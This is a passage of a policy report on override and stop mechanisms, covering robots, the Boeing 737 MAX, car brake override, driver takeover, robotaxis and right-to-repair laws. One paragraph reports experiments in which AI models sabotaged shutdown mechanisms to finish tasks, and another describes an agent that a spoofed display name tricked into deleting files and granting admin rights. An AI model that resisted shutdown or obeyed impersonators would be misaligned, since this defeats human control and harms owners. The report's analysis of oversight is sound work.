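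A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting the power makes it fall. The fall damages the robot even on an empty floor, and if the robot is on a staircase with a child below, the emergency stop may do more harm than whatever prompted it.

A category 1 stop lets the robot sit or kneel before the power is cut, but it relies on the balance software, whose failure may be the reason the person pressed the button. A designer could limit the harm by giving the robot a second or two to lower itself, then cutting the power regardless of what the software is doing. Joints that resist movement without power would also help, because the robot would sink instead of dropping. The chemical plant uses the same approach, with a stop that follows a planned order and a loss of power that also leads to a safe state.

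Cutting the power could also leave the robot's hand clamped around someone's wrist or its body pinning a person to the floor. The rule that a stop must not impair the release of trapped people probably means, in practice, that a bystander must be able to move the robot's joints by hand.

Makers could exploit ISO 13850's exclusion for machines on which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. The maker of a legged machine might omit the button, arguing that cutting the power topples the machine. That argument fails if a controlled stop would reduce the risk, but a regulator would have to be prepared to reject it.

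An AI system that runs partly on remote servers also has the problems Perez associates with distributed systems. A button on the robot's body stops the body, but the remote software may still have tasks scheduled or instructions on their way. If the robot carries these out after a reset, pressing the button has only paused it. A stop in a phone app may halt the remote software without reaching a robot that has lost its connection.

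Some AI models have also resisted being stopped. Perez reports experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with over 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task. Those experiments were designed to provoke a conflict, but another team found shutdown resistance at a rate of about 16% in realistic, harmless scenarios. More usefully for devices, Perez points out that a model's output does nothing until an ordinary program carries it out, so a person can halt the system by cutting off that program, whatever the model produces. A robot's stop button should therefore act on the power or on a separate controller, rather than send the AI a request to stop. That controller should be kept off the network, given what happened with Triton.

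Perez also had two language models classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system. The figure probably overstates how often stops fail, since an incident that somebody stops early may never reach the database. The breakdown by type of harm is more informative. People mostly lacked the technical means to stop AI that caused physical harm, and mostly lacked the legal authority to stop AI that caused informational or economic harm.

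### What to settle before writing "stop button"

The EU's AI Act calls for "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state. Legislators who want a more specific rule have to decide what the safe state is, who may press the button and on what evidence. They should define the safe state first, because the other answers depend on it.

The safe state may change from moment to moment. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". A robot carrying a pan of boiling water likewise needs to put the pan down before sitting. The maker is best placed to work out these cases, but a rule can require the maker to list them and a laboratory to test the emergency stop button in each one.

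If the stopped state is harmless, anyone should be able to press the stop button, and a person's worry is enough evidence to justify it. Perez describes a connected oven that overheats while the only person in the house is a child with no account on the system. A button on the oven would let the child stop it, and a needless press would only delay dinner. If stopping is dangerous, the law has to require more, such as a trained operator or a sensor reading past a set threshold. It must also provide a way for an untrained person to raise the alarm and learn that someone has received it.

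Remote stops need tighter control than buttons because a message from outside may come from anyone, while someone in the kitchen has a reason to be there. Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrator rights because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's.

Restarting a machine calls for a separate decision, and more people should be able to stop it than to restart it. For one robot in a home, a reset by the owner is probably enough. If the fault is in software that thousands of robots share, resetting one does not fix the fault. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX without setting a return date, and lifted the ban in November 2020 after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

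## Taking control back: pilots, drivers and driverless cars

Stopping an aircraft in flight doesn't make it safe, so a person has to take over when its automation goes wrong. Taking over is much harder than pressing a stop button, because the person must notice the fault, work out which system is causing it, know how to disconnect that system, and then fly or drive well enough to recover. The Boeing 737 MAX had an override for its faulty software, two switches that either pilot could reach. Two of the aircraft still crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

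### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX updated an airliner that had been in service since the 1960s. Its new engines were larger and sat further forward. When the nose was already high, they added lift that pushed it higher, which made the control column easier to pull back than certification rules allowed. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System).

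MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle tips the nose up or down. It acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps in and a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at a steep angle. In Boeing's first design, one activation could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, but Boeing later raised that to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took a little under ten seconds. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally.

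The pilots had three ways to respond, and each worked less well than on the previous 737.

| Pilot's action | Previous 737 | MAX as first sold |
|---|---|---|
| Pull back on the control column | Stopped the motor from pushing the nose down | Did not stop MCAS |
| Press the thumb switches on the control wheel | Moved the stabiliser back | Interrupted MCAS, which could start again five seconds later |
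| Flip the cutout switches | One switch cut off the automatic system and left the thumb switches working | Either switch cut off both, so the pilots had to turn a wheel by hand |

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia, with a third pilot in the cockpit, handled the fault by using the cutout switches and landed safely. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft. They countered MCAS more than 20 times but didn't use the switches, and 189 people died in the crash. In Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, the pilots used the switches, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but they were flying so fast that air pressure on the tail made the trim wheel too hard to turn by hand. They restored electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

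Boeing's best defence was that pilots already trained for a runaway stabiliser, a fault with the same remedy, and that the first Lion Air crew had managed it. Investigators also found faults in Lion Air's maintenance, and the Ethiopian crew had left the engines at take-off power. But a runaway stabiliser normally keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped and started. The bad sensor also made the speed readings disagree and set off a stall warning that shook the control column. Pilots therefore had to recognise the fault when it didn't behave as they had trained for, while several other alarms were going off.

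They also had not heard of MCAS. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave it out of the flight manual, reasoning that it would operate only in conditions airline pilots would almost never meet. The FAA agreed, but its training specialists did not know that Boeing had extended the software to low speeds.

The omission had commercial value. Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Part of the MAX's appeal was that existing 737 pilots could switch to it after a short computer course, without simulator training. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million an aircraft if the FAA demanded simulator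 training. Notes from a 2013 meeting recorded the concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Ten seconds was enough for MCAS, in its later form, to complete a full push. Boeing's tests also measured how fast pilots react to a single problem. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, later pointed out that they had triggered the stabiliser movement without the false sensor reading and the alarms that came with it.

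The Democratic majority of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in a report that Boeing had concealed MCAS from pilots. Republican members called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA staff who set pilot training. A jury acquitted the Boeing technical pilot the following year.

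The FAA's 2020 order required changes to MCAS and to pilot training. MCAS now compares readings from the two sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts once for each steep-angle event instead of repeating, and pilots can always counter its nose-down push by pulling back. Pilots must practise in a simulator before flying the aircraft. The limit on the push probably matters most, because a startled pilot's first reaction, pulling back, will work.

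Congress also changed certification law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that acts on flight controls without a command from the crew, including how it can fail, and they face penalties for hiding it. The same law barred the FAA, after a 2022 deadline, from approving an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system, a display that ranks warnings and helps pilots find the cause. The MAX lacks one, and two of its versions were still awaiting approval at the deadline. Congress exempted them and in exchange required Boeing to add another check on the angle readings and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

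### A brake that beats a stuck accelerator

When an accelerator sticks, the driver presses the brake, which may then have to work against the engine's power. In 2009 a floor mat trapped the accelerator of a Lexus near San Diego, and the crash killed four people. Toyota recalled millions of cars. A brake-throttle override cuts engine power when both pedals are down, and it works even if the driver doesn't know it exists.

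On April 16, 2012, NHTSA proposed requiring a brake-throttle override in vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds with electronic throttles. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems*) because every light vehicle sold in the United States for model year 2018 had the override. Nearly all manufacturers had already fitted it to their 2012 models, and the agency did not expect any of them to remove it.

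The industry had not strongly opposed the idea. Of the 37 comments, those from carmakers generally supported the aim but questioned details of the test, such as how fast the car should be going and how far it could travel before stopping. Some enthusiasts wanted an exemption for manual gearboxes, because they press the brake and accelerator together when changing down. But carmakers strongly opposed the other half of the proposal, which covered how completely an engine with an electronic throttle must return to idle after a fault. NHTSA concluded that it could not yet write a workable test for that, and dropped it too.

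Automotive Fleet reported that safety advocates objected that makers might have fitted the override only because a rule was pending, and could later drop it or sell it as an extra. The first claim is doubtful for most 2012 models, which makers must have designed before NHTSA published its proposal, although after Toyota's recalls they could see that a rule or a lawsuit was likely. The override was also cheap, since a few lines of software can use the sensors already in an electronic throttle. Makers earned nothing by leaving it out, so a mandate would have changed little.

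Withdrawing the rule left the United States without a test of how well brake override works. Insurance Journal's *With Vehicle Brake Override Widely Adopted, U.S. Sees No Need for Requirement* (2019) reports that NHTSA will set no braking distance for cars with a stuck accelerator. Since every maker already fitted the feature, a short rule requiring it would have made it permanent at almost no cost. By this report's test, such a rule would not have gone against industry preference, but it would have bound future entrants.

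### How quickly drivers take over

Driver-assistance systems steer, brake and accelerate but leave the driver responsible for the car. When drivers have to intervene, they look up, then put their hands and feet back on the controls, then work out what is happening. Researchers mostly time the return to the controls, which is the easiest step to measure.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or doing something that needed their eyes. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through one takeover in the experiment. That last result suggests that ordinary drivers, who may go years between real emergencies, are slower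 than these figures indicate.

Some drivers also take much longer than average to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take over from the automation when there was no emergency. Their response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Even after taking the wheel, drivers may need time to drive well. In another simulator study, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over control.

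Evidence from real roads is less controlled but more worrying. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it had enough data on 109 crashes to tell how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. By the standards of the simulator studies, these drivers mostly had time to react, but they had stopped looking. The sample includes only crashes, so it can't show how often drivers intervened successfully.

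Attention reminders help up to a point. In a study published in 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, gave 14 people a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Drivers usually responded quickly, but about half of the warnings came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel and wasn't moving it enough for the sensor. Participants learned how to satisfy the system, but not necessarily to watch the road. The study was small and covered only one car model, and cameras that track the eyes would catch some of the drivers who satisfy the wheel sensor without watching the road.

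Regulators outside the United States have written these limits into rules. UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply to systems that drive in a motorway lane without supervision, requires the car to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop itself. That fallback matters because ten seconds is too short for the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that the driver must supervise, and requires a warning within about five seconds of the driver looking away.

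The United States has no equivalent standard, and regulators rely on recalls instead. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings. Four months later NHTSA opened a review of that remedy because crashes had continued. In 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 such systems and found only one "acceptable" and 11 "poor". The market has supplied the brake override but not adequate attention monitoring, because makers sell these systems as a convenience and a system that gives fewer warnings is more pleasant to use.

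### Cars without a steering wheel

A maker can avoid the takeover problem by removing the controls. US law made that difficult, because the braking standard, No. 135, requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. The standard dates from 1995 and was written for human drivers. NHTSA confirmed to Commercial Carrier Journal that an accelerator pedal was never required (*DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*).

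Companies have taken two routes around the standard. One is to request an exemption, as Amazon-owned Zoox did in August 2025. Its robotaxi has inward-facing seats and no pedals or steering wheel, so the company asked to be exempted from parts of eight standards. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), Zoox had to show that its car was at least as safe overall as a compliant one. NHTSA granted the exemption from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

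According to Carrier Management (2026), the exemption requires Zoox to keep its remote operators in the United States, publish maps of where its cars run, and report crashes and inappropriate stops. Zoox can't sell the cars to the public. NHTSA can change the terms as the cars' record develops, or withdraw the exemption.

Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which the company certified itself, began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA estimates that there are 1,000 of the cars and notes that they have no permanently attached brake pedal or steering wheel. The agency wants to know how far Tesla's certification depends on treating some standards as inapplicable. Tesla does seem to treat some standards this way, as DaSilva (2026) reports in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And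 Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* that the company considers the car exempt from the rules on manual controls.

NHTSA has acted as if its rule on pedal force applies to cars with no pedal, though Tesla might argue that it can't. The agency thought it necessary to grant Zoox an exemption from the same standard. In June 2026 it also proposed removing the pedal requirement for cars without manual controls, which would be pointless if the requirement didn't apply to them. Tesla's reasoning isn't public. NHTSA sent the company 21 questions, but the public version of the answers contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). Under self-certification, a company that doesn't ask for an exemption first avoids the conditions and published record that come with one, though it may be audited.

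The June proposal would make both routes unnecessary for brakes. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a driverless car would have to stop in the same distance as any other, and its on-board systems would have to be able to apply the brakes. A brake-fault warning would have to be visible from every seat. A car that a human can also drive would keep all its controls. NHTSA says it is "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop, or what the car should do in response.

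That gap suits the industry, which had been lobbying on manual controls since at least March 2025. Claims Journal's *Automakers, Tech Industry Urge Trump to Speed Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2025) reports that carmakers and technology groups wrote to the Trump administration that month. NHTSA is removing its old requirements before it has decided what should replace them. It has promised performance standards for automated driving, and a three-year, $5 million research consortium will supply data for them. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects the first standards by the end of the current administration.

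### Police officers and firefighters

Emergency crews may need to override a driverless car more urgently than the people in it. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. In late May, a robotaxi from Alphabet's Waymo partly blocked fire engines on their way to a burning apartment building in Dallas, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). After the letter, Zoox recalled its 105 cars because they might fail to detect heavy smoke.

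California has gone furthest in giving emergency crews a way to intervene. Its motor vehicle department has long required a company to file a plan that tells officers how to reach the remote operator, how to get the car off the road and, where possible, how to turn off the automation. A 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, added requirements from July 1, 2026:

- The company must run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials.
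- Each car must have a two-way voice link, so that an officer standing beside it can talk to a remote human operator.
- When officials send an electronic message marking off an emergency area, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes.
- Police can issue the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

A fire crew blocked by a robotaxi depends on a remote assistant to answer, and that assistant needs the authority and the connection to move the car. Senator Markey (2026) told NHTSA that companies' standards and qualifications for these assistants vary widely. The connection is also likely to fail when crews most need it, because a large fire or earthquake can take down the mobile network.

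An officer can get into one of Waymo's converted cars and, once the automation is off, drive it away. A Cybercab or a Zoox has no steering wheel, so the officer has to push or tow it. The proposed brake standard would make this harder because it sensibly requires the parking brake to hold mechanically, so that a car without power doesn't roll down a hill. A car that lost power in front of a fire station would therefore stay there unless somebody could release the brake from outside.

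The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), whose members run licensing and traffic enforcement, wants NHTSA to keep manual brakes for this reason. AAMVA (2026) also asks the agency to settle how a passenger's stop control will work before it stops requiring pedals. But a pedal wouldn't move a stranded car. Emergency crews need a low-speed control or a brake release that works without the network, in the same place on every make of car, and the law requires neither.

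### Should passengers be able to take over?

One argument for passenger control is that the automation does fail, and the passenger may be the only person who can see it. Robotaxis have driven into flooded roads and frozen in busy junctions. A stop button doesn't help a passenger whose car has stopped on a railway crossing and needs to be moved. It is also little help when a car won't pull away because a hostile stranger is standing in front of it, though a steering wheel might lead to a death in that case. AAMVA argues more generally that manual controls have let people deal with situations that nobody planned for, which is a good reason to be slow about removing them.

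The case against passenger override rests on who the passengers are. They may be drunk, asleep, twelve years old or blind, and some take a robotaxi because they can't drive. Even a licensed and sober passenger has not been watching the road, and the takeover studies show that people in that position drive badly when they grab the wheel. A passenger could also press a pedal by accident and override the automation in traffic. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. The company produced that comparison itself, but if it is even roughly right, most takeovers would make the trip more dangerous.

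Both sides are mainly arguing about steering, but passengers who can't be trusted to steer can still judge when they need to get out. A control that makes the car pull over and then unlocks doors that open without power would cover a medical emergency, smoke in the cabin or a car heading into floodwater. Most of the objections to pedals don't apply to it, because it needs no driving skill and the automation would still choose where to stop, which matters on a motorway because stopping in the lane is seldom safe.

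The remaining difficulty is a car whose automation is faulty. The control would then have to act through a separate controller, as a robot's stop button does. That controller could brake firmly if the car hasn't begun to pull over within a few seconds, though this would sometimes leave the car stopped in a lane of traffic. A laboratory could test the separate controller by disabling the main computer and timing the stop.

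NHTSA has said it will handle passenger stops through its power over defects until it has performance standards. That power lets it act against a bad design once the cars are on the road, but the Autopilot and MAX cases suggest that regulators tend to wait for a lot of evidence before they act.

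## Repair access and the right to repair

Repair access counts as an override because it lets an owner, without the maker's consent, keep a function the maker has stopped supporting, change it or turn it off. If a tractor stops at harvest, for example, only the manufacturer's dealers may have the software to restart it. Repair access would let the farmer or a local mechanic restart it. The farmer has a little longer to act than a passenger in a robotaxi driving into floodwater, who needs a control that works within seconds.

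Repair access differs from a stop button in some respects. Repair takes hours or days and usually needs skill, so it is no help in an emergency such as a car fire. Repair access can also make it possible to disable other overrides, because someone who can take a mower apart can remove its blade control.

Repair also involves more money than the earlier cases. Manufacturers and their dealers earn a good deal from repairs, and customers replace a product sooner when it is expensive to fix.

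### Car repair in Massachusetts

In November 2012, more than 85% of Massachusetts voters backed a law requiring carmakers to sell independent shops the diagnostic tools and repair information that dealers get. To avoid a different version in every state, carmakers signed a national agreement on similar terms in January 2014 with two repair trade groups, which agreed in return to stop backing new state laws. *Right to Repair*, published by one of those groups, the Auto Care Association, notes that both the law and the agreement left out telematics, the data that a car sends wirelessly to its maker.

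The gap grew as more cars came with modems. A shop could still plug a computer into the car, but the maker now learned of the fault first. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026), a report by three repair advocates, describes a Lexus app that warns about the oil and offers a button to contact a Lexus dealer.

In November 2020, about three-quarters of Massachusetts voters approved a second law, which covers telematics. From model year 2022, any car with telematics sold in the state must have an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform", through which owners can see the car's mechanical data and share it with a repair shop they choose. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, sued that December. It argued that no such platform existed and that carmakers could not provide this access and still comply with federal safety law.

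The lawsuit delayed the law for years even though the carmakers never won it. Massachusetts promised not to enforce the law while the trial court considered the case, and the court took more than four years. Attorney General Andrea Campbell ended that promise from June 1, 2023, according to her office's *Defendant’s Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiff’s Emergency Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2023). That month NHTSA told carmakers that federal law overrode the state's, because a hacker could use an open platform to steer or brake cars remotely. In August the agency accepted that a short-range wireless link such as Bluetooth could satisfy both laws.

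A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2025. According to Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell*, the judge read the statute narrowly and found no clear conflict with federal law. The Alliance appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit. Bigelow and Wilson (2026), in *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*, report that the court had not ruled by August 24, 2026, and that the attorney general had refused the court's suggestion of mediation.

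The appeal may depend on whether carmakers can comply by switching telematics off. The law applies only to cars that use telematics, so the state argued that a carmaker could disable the system, as Subaru and Kia had done in Massachusetts. Bigelow (2026), in *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*, reports that one appeals judge was "troubled" by this. Disabling telematics puts dealers and independent shops on an equal footing, but owners lose services such as automatic calls for help after a crash. A rule that applies only to products with a certain feature lets the maker comply by dropping the feature.

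Maine's voters passed a similar law in 2023. In April 2026 the state set up a commission to oversee it and moved the deadline for the data platform to September 1, 2027. The Alliance is challenging Maine's law too. In Congress, the REPAIR Act would have given owners and their chosen shops access to wireless data nationwide, but a House committee removed that part in May 2026. The remaining text would mainly turn the industry's existing agreements into law and let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer law, police them. That would fix the agreements' weak enforcement but keep the gap that led to the 2020 vote.

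### John Deere

Farm equipment had a similar history, except that the manufacturer eventually conceded. Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere tractors, makes the only software that can perform every electronic repair on its machines, and it supplied the full version only to authorized dealers.

John Deere (2022) claimed in a fact sheet that farmers didn't need proposed repair laws because repair products were widely available "without legislative mandates". In January 2023, Deere signed a memorandum with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farm organization, promising farmers tools and manuals on fair and reasonable terms. Deere faced no penalty if it broke this promise. In return, the Federation agreed to encourage its state branches not to support repair legislation. Colorado still passed a repair law for farm equipment that year.

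In January 2025 the FTC and several states sued Deere for monopolizing repairs. Deere replied that it could not monopolize a service that its dealers, not Deere, provided. Judge Iain Johnston refused to end the case that June, according to OPE+'s *U.S. District Judge rejects Deere’s motion to end FTC lawsuit on right-to-repair* (2025). Seven weeks later Deere launched PRO Service, a subscription tool that lets owners and independent shops diagnose and reprogram machines.

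John Schmeiser, a retired dealer association executive, told Farm Equipment that Deere was going to offer the software regardless. That may be partly true, since Deere probably began work on it before the FTC sued. But by then Deere had faced years of complaints, proposed laws and a farmers' class action, so it is hard to call the software voluntary.

Deere settled the farmers' class action in April 2026 for $99 million. The farmers' expert had estimated overcharges of $190 million to $387.3 million, according to DTN's *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (2026). The fund comes to less than $500 for each of the more than 200,000 class members, before lawyers' fees. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports that one of the original lead plaintiffs objects that the sum is too small. The judge will consider final approval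 on January 19, 2027.

Deere's settlement with the FTC, announced on July 8, 2026, matters more for repair. Its terms are in the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026), which runs for ten years. The order has the force of law only once Judge Johnston signs it, but Deere promised to comply in the meantime. According to the *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), the FTC wrote several of the terms to stop Deere from getting around the agreement.

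| Way to narrow access | What the order requires | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Charge too much | Prices must reflect, among other factors, what owners and shops can afford | No fixed cap |
| Give dealers a better tool | Others get tools equivalent to the dealers' | Others see the published fixes of Deere's dealer help desk, but need not get the same direct support |
| Move dealers to a new tool | Deere shares it once more than half of its US dealer locations have it | A tool that fewer dealers have can stay exclusive |
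| Make the tool depend on a connection | Reprogramming and diagnostics must work offline | Deere has until December 31, 2026 |
| Let dealers punish customers who do their own repairs | Deere must instruct dealers not to retaliate | The duty falls on Deere, and most dealers are separate businesses |

The order requires Deere to provide whatever a machine needs to work fully "in accordance with factory specifications". An owner may disable an electronic lock, but only to diagnose, maintain or repair the machine. Farmers can therefore keep a function working, but they don't gain a general right to change Deere's design. The order covers only farm equipment. The National Agricultural Law Center notes that a separate suit over Deere's construction and forestry machines is continuing.

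Few people seem to use PRO Service, the new tool, so far. Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a *Wired* article reporting about a thousand daily users a year after its launch. A farmer might need it only a few days a year, so the total number of customers is probably much larger. The reporter thought that many owners didn't know the tool existed. To help fix that, the order requires Deere to write to its recent customers.

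### Parts pairing

Parts pairing can prevent a repair even when the mechanic has the right part and manual. A chip in a component such as a screen, battery or controller carries a serial number, and the product's main computer checks it against the number the maker recorded. If the two don't match, the product may not work, or it may switch off a feature or keep showing a warning. Usually only the maker's software can record a new number, so the maker can block even a genuine part taken from an identical product.

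In 2024, Oregon passed the first law against parts pairing. Under the law, manufacturers of most consumer electronics made from 2025 onward may not use pairing to stop a replacement part from working, reduce the device's performance, or show misleading warnings about the part. Colorado passed similar limits later that year, and Washington State followed in 2025. Apple had opposed the Oregon bill, saying that it would force phones to accept parts of unknown origin. Two weeks after the governor signed it, Apple announced that it would let people repair some iPhones with used Apple parts.

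The laws leave out many of the products where pairing matters most. Oregon's law exempts cars, medical devices and game consoles. Wiens and colleagues complain that software ties car parts to a single vehicle, so a working part from a scrapyard may be useless. The Deere order does cover pairing, which the FTC lists among the repairs farmers must be able to do.

Federal copyright law adds another obstacle, because it generally forbids breaking a software lock even on a product you own. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions that let owners break the lock for some repairs, but the exemptions don't allow anyone to sell the tool for doing it. An owner without programming skills therefore still needs a law that requires the manufacturer to provide the tool. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reports that a federal appeals court rejected two industry groups'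 attempt to undo the exemption for medical devices.

### The European rules

The European Union's repair directive, adopted in June 2024, instead requires manufacturers to repair listed products, including phones, washing machines and refrigerators, at the buyer's request, even after the legal guarantee has ended. The repair must be free or reasonably priced. The duty lasts as long as other EU rules require spare parts to be available, for example seven years after the last sale of a phone model. Manufacturers can't refuse a repair just because someone else has already worked on the product. Member states had until July 31, 2026, to put the directive into national law.

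That duty is useful, but the owner still depends on the maker. Another part of the directive comes closer to an override. It forbids makers from using contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repair, and from blocking independent repairers' use of lawful second-hand, compatible or 3D-printed parts. Makers may obstruct repair only when "legitimate and objective factors" justify it, including the protection of intellectual property. Because nearly all software is intellectual property, a maker could read that exception broadly, and courts will have to decide how far it goes.

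The list of covered products is short. It excludes cars, tractors and smart locks, and the 2013 regulation it cites for vacuum cleaners does not cover robot vacuums. Makers also do not have to repair a product when repair is impossible, which could reward them for designing products that nobody can open.

From February 18, 2027, the EU's battery regulation will require that users be able to remove and replace a product's portable battery using ordinary tools, without heat or solvents. The maker must sell spare batteries for at least five years after the last unit goes on the market and can't use software to block compatible replacements.

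The exemptions follow the makers' main objections:

- For products designed mainly for wet conditions and meant to be washed or rinsed, such as electric toothbrushes, the maker can limit replacement to independent professionals if safety requires it.
- The same allowance covers professional medical imaging, radiotherapy and laboratory diagnostic devices.
- Products that need an uninterrupted power supply and a permanent battery connection for safety are outside the rule, as are some devices whose main job is to collect data.

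Separate EU design rules for phones and tablets, which took effect in June 2025, let manufacturers reserve battery replacement for professionals if the battery keeps at least 80% of its capacity after 1,000 charges and the device survives immersion in water. This is a sensible compromise if the battery lasts, though it leaves the owner of an old phone without the override.

### Security, safety and emissions

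Real incidents support carmakers' security argument. In 2015, two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the mobile network, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A standard platform across all brands could make such an attack worse, since one flaw might expose every car. WBUR (2025) quotes the Alliance's warning that the Massachusetts ruling would bring "potential security risks".

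But the Jeep researchers got in through the manufacturer's own wireless system, with no repair law involved. Closed systems can also be insecure, and their flaws are harder for outsiders to find and fix. Craig Smith, a car-security expert who testified for the state, disputed the carmakers' claim that they could not build a secure open platform, according to Secure Repairs' *Statement on Ruling Upholding Massachusetts Auto Right to Repair Law*. Secure Repairs is an advocacy group, but NHTSA's change of position on short-range links also suggests that such a platform is possible.

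A product can check who is giving it commands without letting the maker decide who may repair it. The Deere order requires secure logins for the company's repair software and lets Deere require independent shops to get the owner's consent. A car could similarly require the owner to be present and approve the mechanic's computer. Fiat Chrysler required independent mechanics in the EU to register and connect to its server before using some diagnostic functions, and defended this as cybersecurity. In October 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that carmakers may not add such conditions to those already in EU law.

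Safety is a better reason to restrict some repairs than others. A badly fitted lithium battery can catch fire, and a slightly misaligned camera can make automatic braking react to the wrong thing. The FTC's 2021 report to Congress, *Nixing the Fix*, found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications for such restrictions. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration likewise found no sign of a widespread safety problem with independent servicing of medical devices, and judged that many independent firms did good work.

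These findings are less conclusive than advocates suggest, because nobody systematically counts injuries from bad repairs, just as nobody used to count deaths in car trunks. But manufacturers have warranty records and accident reports that could show whether dealers' repairs are safer than everyone else's. If they don't produce those records, a regulator can reasonably discount their claim that outside repairs are less safe.

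The safety argument is also a better reason to test repairs than to restrict who makes them. After someone replaces a camera, the car could check it and keep automatic braking off until it passes. A camera that fails is unsafe no matter who installed it, and there is little safety reason to send the owner to a dealer if it passes. The Deere order requires access to tests that confirm whether a repair has worked.

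Emissions rules gave Deere a more specific defence. When a diesel tractor's exhaust-cleaning system detects a fault, the engine cuts its power, and only software can restore it. Farmers call this limp mode. Manufacturers argued that giving owners the software would help them disable pollution controls, which federal law forbids. The risk is real, since the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 2020 that owners had removed the controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about a decade. But those owners used other companies' products while the manufacturers' software was locked, so the locks weren't preventing the removals.

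The EPA told the National Farmers Union in 2023 that the Clean Air Act did not justify keeping repair tools from independent mechanics. The Deere order addresses the risk of tampering by letting an owner reset the engine only in connection with a repair. That seems a fair compromise, because the ban on tampering still applies and a farmer no longer loses a day of harvest to a failed sensor.

### What repair costs in practice

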